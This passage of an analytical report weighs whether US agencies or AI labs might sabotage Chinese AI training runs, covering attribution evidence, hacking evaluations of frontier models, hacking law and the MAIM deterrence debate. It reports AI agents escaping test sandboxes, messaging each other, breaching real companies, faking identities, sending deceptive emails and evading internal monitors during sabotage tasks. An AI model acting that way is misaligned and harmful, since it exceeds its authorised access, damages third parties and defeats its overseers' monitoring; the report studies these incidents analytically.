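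An unnamed expert told Feng that NightEagle's main aim was to steal intelligence. In one case the group took emails from an organisation's key accounts for nearly a year. After China's large-model industry took off, the group began sustained attacks on sectors using large models. A saboteur could use the same access, but neither QiAnXin nor the expert is reported to have accused the group of altering code or deleting backups.

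QiAnXin places NightEagle in North America because it works only between 9 pm and 6 am Beijing time, according to The Hacker News (2025). In summer those hours are 9 am to 6 pm in Washington, which fits an American agency. But they would also suit an office in Toronto or Bogotá, or a hacker anywhere who prefers to work while the victim's staff are asleep, so they are weak evidence on their own.

### What Chinese officials and analysts fear

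In August 2026, Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials were growing anxious about Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to OODA Loop's *China is getting more anxious about Mythos before Trump meets Xi*, they thought the United States might use such models as offensive weapons and asked why Anthropic denied China access even for normal purposes. Washington had cut off all foreign access to the model in June, according to The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world*.

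The Standard's *China fears US uses AI models as weapons* reported that Beijing had no immediate plan to act against Anthropic or other American developers, but was drafting countermeasures in case Washington moved first, including sanctions and placement on China's restricted-entity list. All three outlets relayed Bloomberg's unnamed sources, so their reports do not confirm one another. None mentions a fear specifically about training runs.

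In April, Anthropic announced Mythos and gave selected companies access to it for defensive work. That month, China-based analysts at IDC, a consulting firm, pointed out that Chinese banks, power companies and hospitals use much of the same open-source software as their American counterparts. The selected companies could use Mythos to find flaws in that software and fix them quickly, while Chinese suppliers would have to find them on their own. IDC expected attacks by foreign states to become more covert and efficient, according to ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*.

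The same disadvantage would apply to training clusters, which also depend on open-source software. It would be partly temporary, because once developers publish a fix for an open-source program, a Chinese lab can install it too. An anonymous Chinese security researcher whom ChinaTalk translated was more concerned that Mythos would let unskilled people carry out serious attacks. If it did, attacks would be harder to attribute, because a sophisticated break-in would no longer point so clearly to a state.

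Chinese security companies have also discussed threats to training itself. After the attacks on DeepSeek, an expert at the security company 360 listed data poisoning and backdoors among the dangers during training and use, and warned that AI companies might face state-level opponents. Xiao called for China to protect large-model platforms as critical infrastructure and to trace where their data comes from. Both men's companies sell security, which gives them a reason to stress the danger. Guo and Ma do not quote either man describing an actual case of sabotaged training.

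### Why the silence proves little

A lab may not know that someone has sabotaged its run. Tian Keyu's former colleagues say that ByteDance engineers worked on Goku's failures for two months before they suspected that someone was causing them. Security researchers took far longer to explain fast16, which became widely known about two decades after it was built.

A lab that finds an intruder may keep quiet, because an announcement would worry customers and investors and reveal to the attacker which checks had worked. ByteDance made its public statement about its intern in response to rumours. A US agency that sabotaged a run would be unlikely to announce it, and the NSA's refusal to confirm or deny involvement would not indicate whether it was responsible.

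The Chinese government often publicises what it says is American hacking. It would have a strong reason to release any proof of an attack on a leading lab. But by its own account, the main attacks on the time centre had ended 16 months before it accused the NSA of them. With a similar delay, the public would not hear about sabotage in autumn 2026 until early 2028.

The lack of public reports of US sabotage should lower a reader's suspicion only a little. If someone initially thought it 10 per cent likely that sabotage had happened, and thought that any sabotage would have had a 30 per cent chance of becoming public by now, hearing nothing should lower their estimate to about 7 per cent. The silence is stronger evidence against the destruction of a whole cluster, which hundreds of people would notice, than against small errors introduced into a model's training.

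### Telling sabotage from an ordinary failure

Ordinary technical problems are enough to explain why DeepSeek failed to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips in 2025. DeepSeek was moving a very demanding job to chips and software with little record of long training runs, and Huawei's own engineers could not make it work. DeepSeek could train again when it went back to Nvidia chips, which suggests that the problem lay in the new system and not in DeepSeek's data or staff. The failure could still look suspicious because it delayed an important model, embarrassed a company under US sanctions, and left DeepSeek dependent on American chips. Tampering limited to Huawei's products would also have made training fail on Ascend chips but not on Nvidia's, but nobody has published evidence of such tampering.

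An illustrative calculation shows why a failed run is such weak evidence. Suppose that saboteurs attack 10 of every 1,000 runs and that 8 of those 10 fail. Suppose also that 30 per cent of the other 990 runs, or 297, fail for ordinary reasons. Then:

chance that a failed run was sabotaged = 8 ÷ (8 + 297) = 2.6 per cent

The answer depends heavily on how often runs fail anyway. The table keeps the other invented numbers the same.

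| Ordinary failure rate | Ordinary failures | Chance that a failed run was sabotaged |
|---|---|---|
| 30 per cent | 297 | 2.6 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 99 | 7.5 per cent |
| 2 per cent | About 20 | About 29 per cent |

A failure on a new and unreliable system is less suspicious than the same failure on a cluster that has completed dozens of runs. Even on the reliable cluster, an ordinary cause is still more likely than sabotage under these assumptions.

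More specific evidence can change the answer quickly, as the altered software and the access log reportedly did at ByteDance. It also matters whether the fault changes when engineers start to look for it, because a broken cable does not react to an investigation. CNCERT says the intruders at the time centre investigated every restart and every file change on the computers they controlled. They also had to switch off the antivirus program before using an early version of one tool, and doing so left entries in the program's log.

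Suppose investigators find an unauthorised change to the training software in half of the sabotaged runs that fail, but in only one in 1,000 ordinary failures. With an ordinary failure rate of 30 per cent, finding such a change would raise the chance that a failed run had been sabotaged from 2.6 to about 93 per cent, but it would not show that the saboteur was American. In the two Chinese cases in which a court ordered someone to pay for damage to AI work, at the Beijing technology company and at ByteDance, the company itself had given that person a login.

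## Whether US AI companies could or would do it

The leading US labs build models that are good at hacking and can run them without the restrictions they place on customers. Their engineers also know how large training runs work and fail, which most criminals and intelligence officers would have to learn. A lab has some of what it would need to sabotage a Chinese run. But US law prohibits companies from breaking into a rival's computers, and a lab can pursue the same aim more safely by lobbying in Washington.

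### How well the models can hack

In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, evaluated Mythos Preview, the first version of Anthropic's Mythos. Some tests were capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must find a weakness in a system and use it to retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview solved 73 per cent of the expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

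AISI also tested models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an attacker has to take over step by step. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network and has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed half the steps on average. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May a newer version of Mythos Preview had also finished a second range, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on industrial systems.

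OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and rated it Critical for cybersecurity, a level none of its earlier models had reached. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that, with the right tools and access, a model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

The rating is based partly on tests that OpenAI describes in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Experts gave Astra a goal and the target's source code but no hints. In 29 hours, it broke into a copy of a widely used web browser that lacked some of the public release's protections, and it adapted the attack to the official version in another 12 hours. Within 12 hours, it also found a way to gain higher privileges on a hardened operating system.

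Irregular, a security company that tests models for OpenAI and Anthropic, gave Astra 226 tasks on real software and hardware with no planted weaknesses. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 63 per cent of the easy tasks, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14 per cent. Neither model solved any of the seven hardest tasks, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

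| Test | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (AISI) | Take over a simulated company network | Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 attempts, later 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (AISI) | Take over a simulated industrial network | Newer Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 attempts |
| FrontierCyber (Irregular) | Find and exploit flaws in real products | Astra: 86 of 226 tasks; GPT-5.6 Sol: 34 |
| CyScenarioBench (Irregular, in OpenAI's system card) | Carry out long attacks with many stages | Astra: 9 of 10 tasks at least once, 59 per cent of attempts |
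| SRE-Bench (OpenAI) | Work out how a program functions without its source code | Astra: 99.2 per cent within four attempts |

### What the tests leave out

AISI's experts build each range as a chain of weaknesses, so it always contains a route to the goal. The attacker also starts with access to the network. An intruder at a Chinese lab would first have to get into the network, then find the training cluster among the company's other systems, and might find no usable weakness along the way.

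AISI says it cannot be sure that Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system, because its test ranges have no security staff or software looking for intruders and don't penalize the model for setting off an alarm. A model that fails seven out of ten attempts in these tests still gets all ten, whereas a real lab might fix the weakness after the first.

Staying hidden seems to be harder for the models than getting in. OpenAI reports that in a set of short tasks by Irregular, Astra succeeded every time at finding and exploiting flaws and at simulated network attacks, but only 52 per cent of the time at evasion. If an operation had five steps and Astra had a 52 per cent chance of escaping notice at each, it would get through all five unnoticed only about 4 per cent of the time. This is only a rough guide, because real steps differ in difficulty and affect one another. Staying hidden matters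 most for silent corruption, which works only while the operators don't know about it.

None of these tests involves damaging a training run. The makers of fast16 needed detailed knowledge of the simulation software they attacked, and a saboteur would need similar knowledge of a Chinese lab's training code. Astra's skill at working out how programs function would help once an intruder had copied that code. Labs also share a good deal of open-source software. But finding a change that harms a model without showing up in the loss is a research problem. An American lab could study it on its own clusters, which gives it an advantage over almost any other private attacker.

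OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when told to carry out certain sabotage tasks. Those monitors track the model's reasoning and actions. Engineers at a Chinese lab would see only the traces an intruder left on the lab's machines, so the result cannot show whether they would notice the sabotage.

### The breaches of 2026

Agents from US labs have already broken into outside organisations, although the labs say nobody told the agents to. An agent is a model that carries out long tasks by itself, using tools such as a command line. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents entered the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets.

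OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the breach to a hacking test with 898 tasks, 198 of which OpenAI's models had never solved. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but some of those stuck on unsolved tasks got onto the internet, left messages for one another and looked for answers elsewhere. They ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and gained high-level access to several of its clusters. Some also gained full administrator access to a research cluster on OpenAI's own network.

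Of these incidents, the agents' access to OpenAI's cluster comes closest to what a saboteur would need, because it involved a leading AI lab's internal machines. But the agents started out on OpenAI's infrastructure, an advantage that someone attacking DeepSeek from California wouldn't have. OpenAI had also missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

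OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models entered real organisations' systems. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which ran the test environment.

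In one case, the fictional company that Claude was supposed to attack had the same name as a real company's website. Claude could not reach the fictional company and attacked the real one instead, obtaining passwords and access to several hundred rows of data. In another, Claude published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems before the website that hosted it removed it. In the third, Claude scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

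The attacks that Anthropic describes used simple methods, such as exploiting weak passwords, yet neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached had noticed them. Anthropic itself found all three incidents only in late July, though the earliest dated from April. Hugging Face did detect the attack on its systems, which was much larger. These cases suggest that a model can enter an ordinary company unnoticed, but they are weaker evidence about a lab that expects foreign spies.

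AISI, a British government body, had a similar problem. In an exercise with seven models, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The agents created false identities on the programming site GitHub and sent deceptive emails. A foreign victim could have traced those actions to the British state.

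The Hugging Face breach also delayed American training. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced runs for two weeks while it strengthened its defences, and did not restart one large run until 28 August, more than five weeks after it linked its agents to the breach. The pause is only a loose guide to how long a Chinese lab would need after finding an intruder, because OpenAI also had to correct its own models' behaviour and had other reasons for caution, including Astra's abilities.

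### If the victim were a Chinese lab

None of the published accounts names a Chinese lab as a victim, but an accident of this kind could easily involve one. In the Hugging Face incident, an agent also broke into an application on another company's cloud service. The application was running a related hacking test, and the agent was looking for answers from earlier attempts. A Chinese lab that runs the same public tests would be an attractive target for the same reason. A Chinese company could also become a target if its name happened to match that of a fictional one.

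Such a breach would not be sabotage as defined here, because nobody would have intended to harm a training run. But the Chinese lab might think it was sabotage, since it would find an American lab's model, or traffic from an American cloud provider, inside its systems, and Chinese officials already fear that the United States might use Mythos as a weapon.

The American lab might be the first to learn of the breach, and would then have to decide whether to tell the victim. Within three days of identifying the incidents, Anthropic contacted the organisations its models had breached, but it had not yet reached one of them when it published its account. A lab that told a Chinese competitor would be admitting that its own model had broken in. If it kept quiet and the Chinese lab discovered the breach later, the silence would look like evidence that the breach was deliberate.

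Logs could help clear up a misunderstanding, because an agent looking for test answers leaves different traces from one searching for checkpoints or training code. A record of the agent's reasoning would also help show what it was trying to do. Anthropic was in talks to give METR, an independent AI evaluator, access to its transcripts, but Beijing might not trust an American organisation. After the events of July, a company that did attack a Chinese lab could also blame a runaway agent, which would make an honest explanation harder to believe.

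It is unclear whether such accidents are becoming less likely. OpenAI reported that in a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra never did. But later in September, AISI found that in its own simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised attacks through the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Astra's better behaviour in OpenAI's test may not carry over to other situations.

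### The law on private hacking

The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to obtain information by entering a computer without authorisation, or to intentionally cause damage without authorisation by sending a program, information or command. The law defines damage as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. That covers both stopping a training run, which impairs its availability, and corrupting one, which impairs its integrity.

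The law also protects computers outside the United States if their use affects American commerce or communications. A Chinese cluster that trains models for American users would probably qualify. Intentional damage that causes serious enough loss carries up to ten years in prison for a first offence, and victims can sue.

A company that has suffered theft is not exempt, because the offence depends on whether the computer's owner gave permission, even if that owner is the thief. Congress kept to this principle in a 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information, which authorised companies to defend their own networks but not with measures that substantially harm someone else's.

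The rule also has a practical reason. Hackers often work through other people's machines, and distillers often work through resellers, so a company that strikes back may hit a hospital, a university or an honest customer. Even if a US company identified the right lab, its retaliation could start a dispute between governments that it had no authority to conduct.

Enforcement is less certain than the text of the law. In 2010, The New York Times reported that after hackers in China broke into Google, the company's engineers gained access to a computer in Taiwan that they suspected was a source of the attacks. No prosecution is publicly known. But Google was investigating, and is not reported to have damaged anything. A government that welcomed harm to a Chinese lab might also decline to prosecute, but the usual time limit for federal crimes is five years, so a later administration could bring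 charges. A presidential pardon would not prevent charges under California's computer crime law.

Members of Congress have tried several times to give companies more freedom. The Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, which representatives introduced in 2017 and again in 2019, would have given hacking victims a defence against prosecution for some "hack-back", meaning intrusion into an attacker's computers. After notifying the FBI, victims could have disrupted a continuing attack or deleted their own stolen files. But the bill excluded the intentional destruction of other people's data, so it would not have allowed a US lab to wreck a Chinese model. It would also have been little use against distillation, because answers used in training become part of the model's parameters, and a victim can't delete them separately.

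A more radical idea is to revive letters of marque, which governments once issued to authorise private ships to attack enemy vessels. The US Constitution lets Congress grant them, but Congress has not done so since the War of 1812. A House bill introduced in August 2025 would let the president issue them against foreign cybercriminals. To use them against a Chinese lab, the president would presumably have to classify distillation as cybercrime. Neither this bill nor any hack-back bill appears to have become law.

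In its 2026 cyber strategy, the Trump administration promises incentives for private companies to identify and disrupt adversaries' networks. It also mentions using AI to "securely scale network defense and disruption", as Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* notes. Companies can disrupt networks without hacking them, as Microsoft does when it obtains court orders to take control of internet domains that criminals use. The strategy also cannot change the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, so a lab that treated it as permission to attack a Chinese cluster would take a serious legal risk.

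### Why a company might want to

An American lab might want to sabotage a Chinese run because it fears losing its lead. Some Chinese models have been catching up, at least in hacking ability. In July 2026, AISI found that Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched closed American models released four to seven months earlier. The gap for open models had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

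However, when British and American government testers examined Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July, it failed to produce a complete attack in any of 41 tasks, while leading US models did so in 20, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. November's US restrictions may also widen the gap. A lab relying on this evidence would not see a clear emergency.

Anger over distillation is another motive, especially as bans have failed to stop it. People who think a competitor is stealing from them may persuade themselves that the usual rules no longer apply. Hacking may add to the anger, as Anthropic reported in 2025 that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations.

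Some people in the industry also believe the outcome of the competition will shape the world's future. In its paper on 2028, Anthropic argues that whichever political system produces the most advanced AI will influence the rules for its use. It warns that a Chinese lead could allow automated repression on a vast scale. It also thinks the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they act now. Someone who accepted all this could conclude that sabotage would do less harm than losing the competition.

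But that conclusion does not follow from Anthropic's argument. The paper describes the competition as a contest without a finish line, so delaying one Chinese run by a few weeks would matter less. Anthropic also hopes that a secure lead would make it easier to work with Chinese experts on AI safety. Sabotage would make that cooperation much harder if it were discovered.

### Why a company would probably hold back

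A company would bear most of the risk of sabotage but receive only part of the benefit. If OpenAI secretly delayed DeepSeek by a month, Anthropic, Google and other American competitors would benefit too. Other Chinese labs might gain customers that DeepSeek lost. But if the attack became known, OpenAI would face prosecutors, lawsuits and any Chinese retaliation alone.

Customers would have another reason to leave a lab that had hacked a company. Banks, hospitals and governments increasingly let AI agents work inside their systems, and they would have to consider whether the lab might misuse that access. Nvidia would face a similar loss of trust over a backdoor in its chips, but labs may be easier to replace because several American companies sell comparable models.

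Sabotaging Chinese training runs would also harm some Americans. When Hugging Face investigated the July breach, it first tried American models, but they refused to process the attackers' commands, so it used Z.AI's open model GLM-5.2. Sherman (2026) concludes in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that Chinese models can sometimes improve American security. If someone had spoiled GLM-5.2's training, Hugging Face would have had one less tool to defend itself with.

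Keeping an operation secret would also be difficult. Suppose that 20 employees know about it and that each has a 2 per cent chance of revealing it in any one year. If their decisions are independent, then:

chance that it stays secret for five years = 0.98^(20 × 5) = 13 per cent

The 2 per cent is a guess, but AI researchers have opposed projects they considered wrong before. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a protest against the company's work on a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google decided not to renew the contract. Employees would probably put up stronger resistance to an illegal attack on other researchers, some of whom they may know personally.

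Since the summer of 2026, labs have also watched their own models more closely. OpenAI now monitors all internal work in which Astra uses tools, including the model's reasoning, and the system alerts staff who can stop the work. An executive or employee who wanted to use Astra against a Chinese lab would have to switch off the monitoring or recruit the people who run it. Either could instead run an openly available model on rented machines, but would lose much of the advantage of working at a leading lab.

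Lobbying is legal, costs less than sabotage, and may achieve more. In its 2028 paper, Anthropic asks the US government to tighten export controls, act against distillation and speed up the adoption of AI in democracies. The limits on overseas computing may delay Moonshot, and a company could hardly cause as long a delay by breaking into a cluster unnoticed. A company can also argue for export controls openly.

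Together, these considerations make it unlikely that a US lab's leadership would deliberately choose sabotage, as long as the leadership weighs the consequences sensibly and the law stays as it is. They are less likely to stop an employee who believes that the race will decide humanity's future, and they do almost nothing to prevent an agent from attacking a Chinese company by mistake.

### Working for the government

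A lab would take on less risk by helping a government agency than by acting alone. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act exempts lawfully authorised activity by US intelligence and law enforcement agencies. The agency would make the decision and bear most of the responsibility, and secrecy laws would discourage employees from talking. The agency would still need its own legal authority to attack a Chinese cluster lawfully.

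A company can be involved to different degrees. If it sells an agency the same model it sells to everyone else, it may not know or intend what the agency does with it. It is more closely involved if it removes the model's safeguards or trains a special version for hacking. If its engineers explain how to damage a training run without detection, knowing that the agency plans to do so, they take part in the sabotage. The engineers' knowledge could be more valuable to the agency than the model, because agencies already have skilled hackers but few people who have managed a training run on thousands of chips.

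US agencies buy and test frontier models. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each to develop AI for national security. The US government was also among the first testers of GPT-6 Astra, according to the blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026). There appears to be no public evidence that an agency has used a frontier model against a Chinese lab, though an agency would normally keep such an operation secret.

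Anthropic's dispute with the government shows that a lab may try to limit how the government uses its models, and may be penalized for it. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a "supply chain risk", and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology. According to the blog post, this was because Anthropic had refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Hacking foreign computers was not one of the stated points of dispute.

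Just Security reports that several agencies got around the ban to test Mythos for defensive purposes after Anthropic announced the model. In September the Commerce Secretary said he trusted Anthropic, but two days later a Pentagon official said the company was still a supply chain risk. An agency that wanted a model for an attack could use one from another lab, such as Astra, which is at least as capable as Mythos on some measures.

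A company's limits also depend on whether it can see what a customer does. It can monitor requests that pass through its own servers. If an agency runs a copy of the model on an isolated, classified network, the company may have to rely on the agency's word about how it uses the model, and might never learn that the agency had used it to help sabotage a Chinese training run.

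## The argument that governments will sabotage rival AI projects

The best-known account of why a government would want to sabotage a rival's AI project is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang then headed Scale AI, a company that supplies training data.

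They are concerned about superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state with sole control of such a system might be able to dominate every other state, and a state that lost control of one might endanger everyone. Because other states would be in danger either way, the three expect rivals to disable the project before it is finished. They give an example of an escalation ladder, from the mildest step to the most severe.

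| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Spying on a lab's messages, staff and buildings |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing the model, quietly degrading its training, making chips fail more often |
| Overt cyberattack | Deleting code, openly disrupting a data centre or its power plant |
| Physical attack | Striking a data centre or its power plant |
| Broader hostilities | Attacking many data centres, threatening targets unrelated to AI |

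They think physical attacks will probably be unnecessary, because the milder steps should be enough.

### A prediction and a recommendation

MAIM is both a prediction and a recommendation. Hendrycks and colleagues predict that states will sabotage any AI project that looks like a bid for dominance, and claim that AI powers already face this threat, even if they have not recognised it. They also recommend that states keep their AI projects open to attack. The model is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each remained vulnerable to the other. AI powers would agree to leave data centres unfortified, build them far from cities, accept inspections, and tell each other what would provoke an attack. They would also develop better cyberattacks, so that they would not have to use missiles.

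In their April 2025 article *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney complain that the paper blurs its prediction with its recommendation. A commenter who defended the paper agreed that it could have been clearer. The difference matters because a government could believe the prediction and reject the recommendation. The United States might expect Chinese sabotage and respond by fortifying its data centres, hiding its progress and threatening massive retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney describe this response as risky, but not obviously riskier than a badly coordinated version of MAIM. The recommendation also makes the prediction look less secure, because states would need to agree to stay vulnerable only if they could otherwise protect themselves.

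More than a year and a half after the paper appeared, no US attack on a Chinese training run is publicly known. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks why threats or sabotage beyond export controls aren't already visible. One answer is that no project yet looks enough like a bid for dominance, in which case the prediction has not really been tested.

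The argument rests on five premises:

1. A large lead in AI would threaten the rival's survival.
2. The rival would see the lead coming.
3. The rival could disable the project for long enough to matter.
4. The rival would prefer the risks of sabotage to the risks of waiting.
5. The threat of sabotage would restrain the leader.

If the threat restrains the leader, nobody has to carry it out. Sabotage becomes likely when the rival is able and willing to attack and the leader goes ahead anyway. If each of the first four premises has a 70 per cent chance of being true, given that the ones before it are true, the chance that a rival is able and willing to attack is 24 per cent.

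### Whether a lead would threaten the rival's survival

Hendrycks and colleagues fear that superintelligence could produce weapons that cancel out a rival's nuclear deterrent, for instance by finding its submarines and mobile missile launchers or by shooting down its missiles. The most likely route to a large enough lead in AI to build such weapons is what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research without human help and design their own successors. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does research at 100 times human speed. Even if these copies made progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into one year.

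Wildeford and Delaney doubt that one country would get so far ahead. Progress may stay gradual, and when they wrote, China was only about six months behind. China could also steal the leading model, and a nuclear power could probably protect enough of its weapons to retaliate even if it was behind in AI. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), the political scientist James Fearon similarly argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence.

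Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a short lead in time can turn into a huge lead in ability once research speeds up. Suppose that Chinese labs are seven months behind, in line with Epoch AI's average estimate, and that an American lab starts a recursion that makes its research ten times faster. By the time a Chinese lab reaches the same starting point:

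American progress in the meantime = 7 months × 10 = 70 months of research at the old pace

The Chinese lab would then be almost six years behind, measured at the old pace of progress. The example assumes that the speed-up is immediate and lasts the whole seven months, and that nobody steals the improved model. A theft could close most of the gap almost immediately.

The reply makes a dangerous lead plausible but does not establish that one is coming. Whether a government attempts sabotage, though, depends more on what its leaders believe than on what is technically possible. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, note that American AI might provoke an attack merely because a rival perceives it as a severe threat. Rendall and colleagues think that policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete experience of it. Hendrycks and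 Khoja answer that many national security analysts already understand the stakes, and that intelligence agencies spy on rivals and prepare attacks even when the stakes are low. That is a good reason to expect spying and preparation, but political leaders would probably decide whether to attack, and they may be harder to persuade.

A government might also sabotage a rival's AI project because it feared an accident. An AI that escaped its makers' control could harm both China and the United States, so either might want to stop a reckless project even if it trusted the other's intentions.

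### Whether the rival would see it coming

Deterrence usually depends on a red line, an act that one side tells the other not to commit. MIRI gives three conditions for a useful one: nobody can reach the forbidden goal without crossing it, the other side can monitor it, and both sides can understand it. Hendrycks has suggested fully automated AI research by thousands of AI systems as a red line for MAIM. He expects this process to take months, which would leave time to detect and disrupt it.

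MIRI doubts that sabotage would work. AI already helps with AI research and will probably take over more of it gradually, so no single day's change would clearly justify an attack. By the time the research was fully automated, it might be too late. Setting an earlier threshold for an attack is also difficult, because a model that gets better at ordinary programming gets better at AI research too. Even a model's own developers cannot predict exactly what it will be able to do, and a foreign agency knows less than they do.

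Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states could obtain them by threatening sabotage. MIRI considers this circular, because a state must already be able to detect that a red line has been crossed before it can threaten to respond, and it wants inspections in order to detect this.

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest article by Jason Ross Arnold in AI Frontiers, which Hendrycks edits, considers what happens when the monitoring fails. If the United States missed a breakthrough, it would not act in time. If it saw a threat that was not there, it might attack an ordinary project and start a conflict. In one example, the United States notices that China is stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that China is racing ahead, when China is really preparing a national cloud computing service. The large Nvidia orders that Chinese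 companies placed in October 2026 could lead to the same mistake.

Chips and data centres are the easiest things to count, but better algorithms can matter as much. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior US officials in January 2025 because DeepSeek had achieved so much with comparatively little hardware. Leading Chinese companies often release their models openly, which lets outsiders study them, but this would not reveal automated research inside a lab before a release. According to the AI Frontiers article, Chinese labs are also much harder to infiltrate than Western ones. A country that feared sabotage would also have a reason to publish false information to make its progress look slower.

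#### Hidden and distributed training

Most large training runs need many chips close together, because the chips work in lockstep. A foreign agency can therefore look for a large building that uses an unusual amount of power and cooling. If labs find ways to train across many smaller sites, each site might look like an ordinary commercial data centre. Wildeford and Delaney think such methods, or concealed underground facilities, might allow a project to proceed in relative secrecy.

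Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier AI still needs billions of dollars of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that they are difficult to hide underground. This answer is reasonable for today's largest runs but weaker for research that improves algorithms, which needs fewer chips in any one place. It may become weaker still as training methods change.

They also argue that a red line does not have to be precise. American generals have indicated that the United States might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without specifying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the US power grid. States could clarify their limits over time by talking, or by starting with mild sabotage as a warning. But a power cut is obvious to everyone, and the attacker knows it caused one, whereas a lab that is automating its research a little more each month may believe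 it has not crossed any line.

### Whether sabotage would last long enough

How long a delay a saboteur needs depends on whether it is ahead or behind. A follower that wants to prevent a monopoly has to delay the leader for long enough to catch up. If China were seven months behind, it would have to delay every leading American lab by about seven months, roughly eight times the 26 days that five extra stops a day would add to a 100-day training run. A leader that wants to stay ahead can benefit from a much shorter delay.

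MIRI argues that sabotage can slow AI development but probably not stop it. Labs can return to an earlier checkpoint, and an attack on hardware would have to reach many machines of different types, run by different organisations, before anyone turned off the power. Even Stuxnet probably affected only 11 per cent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached.

In two series of tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, players representing the United States and China have often covertly sabotaged each other's projects. According to MIRI, both sides usually continued more slowly, and Abecassis had not yet seen espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes stop AI development. He calls this a limited sample. The players also faced no real consequences, and the results depend on how effective the organisers assume sabotage to be. Still, the exercises suggest an easily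 overlooked outcome, in which sabotage becomes a routine hindrance to AI development but neither prevents it nor leads to war.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that deterrence would work only for a time. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI at least as capable as the best people in every cognitive field.) Sabotage can disable a large cluster, but better algorithms and chips keep reducing the computing power a given model needs, so a lab might eventually get past today's frontier without a large data centre. They also note that even in wars between states with strong cyber forces, cyberattacks have rarely caused severe damage to a chosen target.

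Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the arrangement would be temporary, and hope it would last for some years, until states could reach an agreement they can verify. By that standard, sabotage only needs to keep slowing a project while governments negotiate. The evidence from the exercises fits this claim better than the stronger claim that sabotage could disable a project.

#### Hardened facilities

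A government could try to protect its project instead of hiding it. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as a normal one and push total spending to several hundred billion dollars. Cooling it and adding chips later would be difficult. It would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff, and a rival could sabotage it during construction.

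The delay is a strong argument against a bunker for a country whose lead is only months long, because it could lose that lead during construction. A government that started early enough might not mind the delay. Protection against hackers does not require a bunker. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that a well-funded project could use large numbers of AI systems to find and fix its own security flaws. If that worked, missiles might be the only remaining means of attack, which they think would make deterrence dangerously unstable. For example, a state might fire at a data centre because it wrongly believed that its rival's most advanced model was inside.

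Barnett and Scher describe a narrow range of security levels in which mutual sabotage is possible. Security has to be strong enough to keep terrorists and other non-state groups from stealing the models, but weak enough for rival states to see each other's progress and interfere. They also warn that governments are slow and may not develop the means of sabotage in time.

### Whether a state would take the risk

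Sabotage makes sense to a government only if it reduces one danger by more than it increases another. In a simplified form, a government should attack if:

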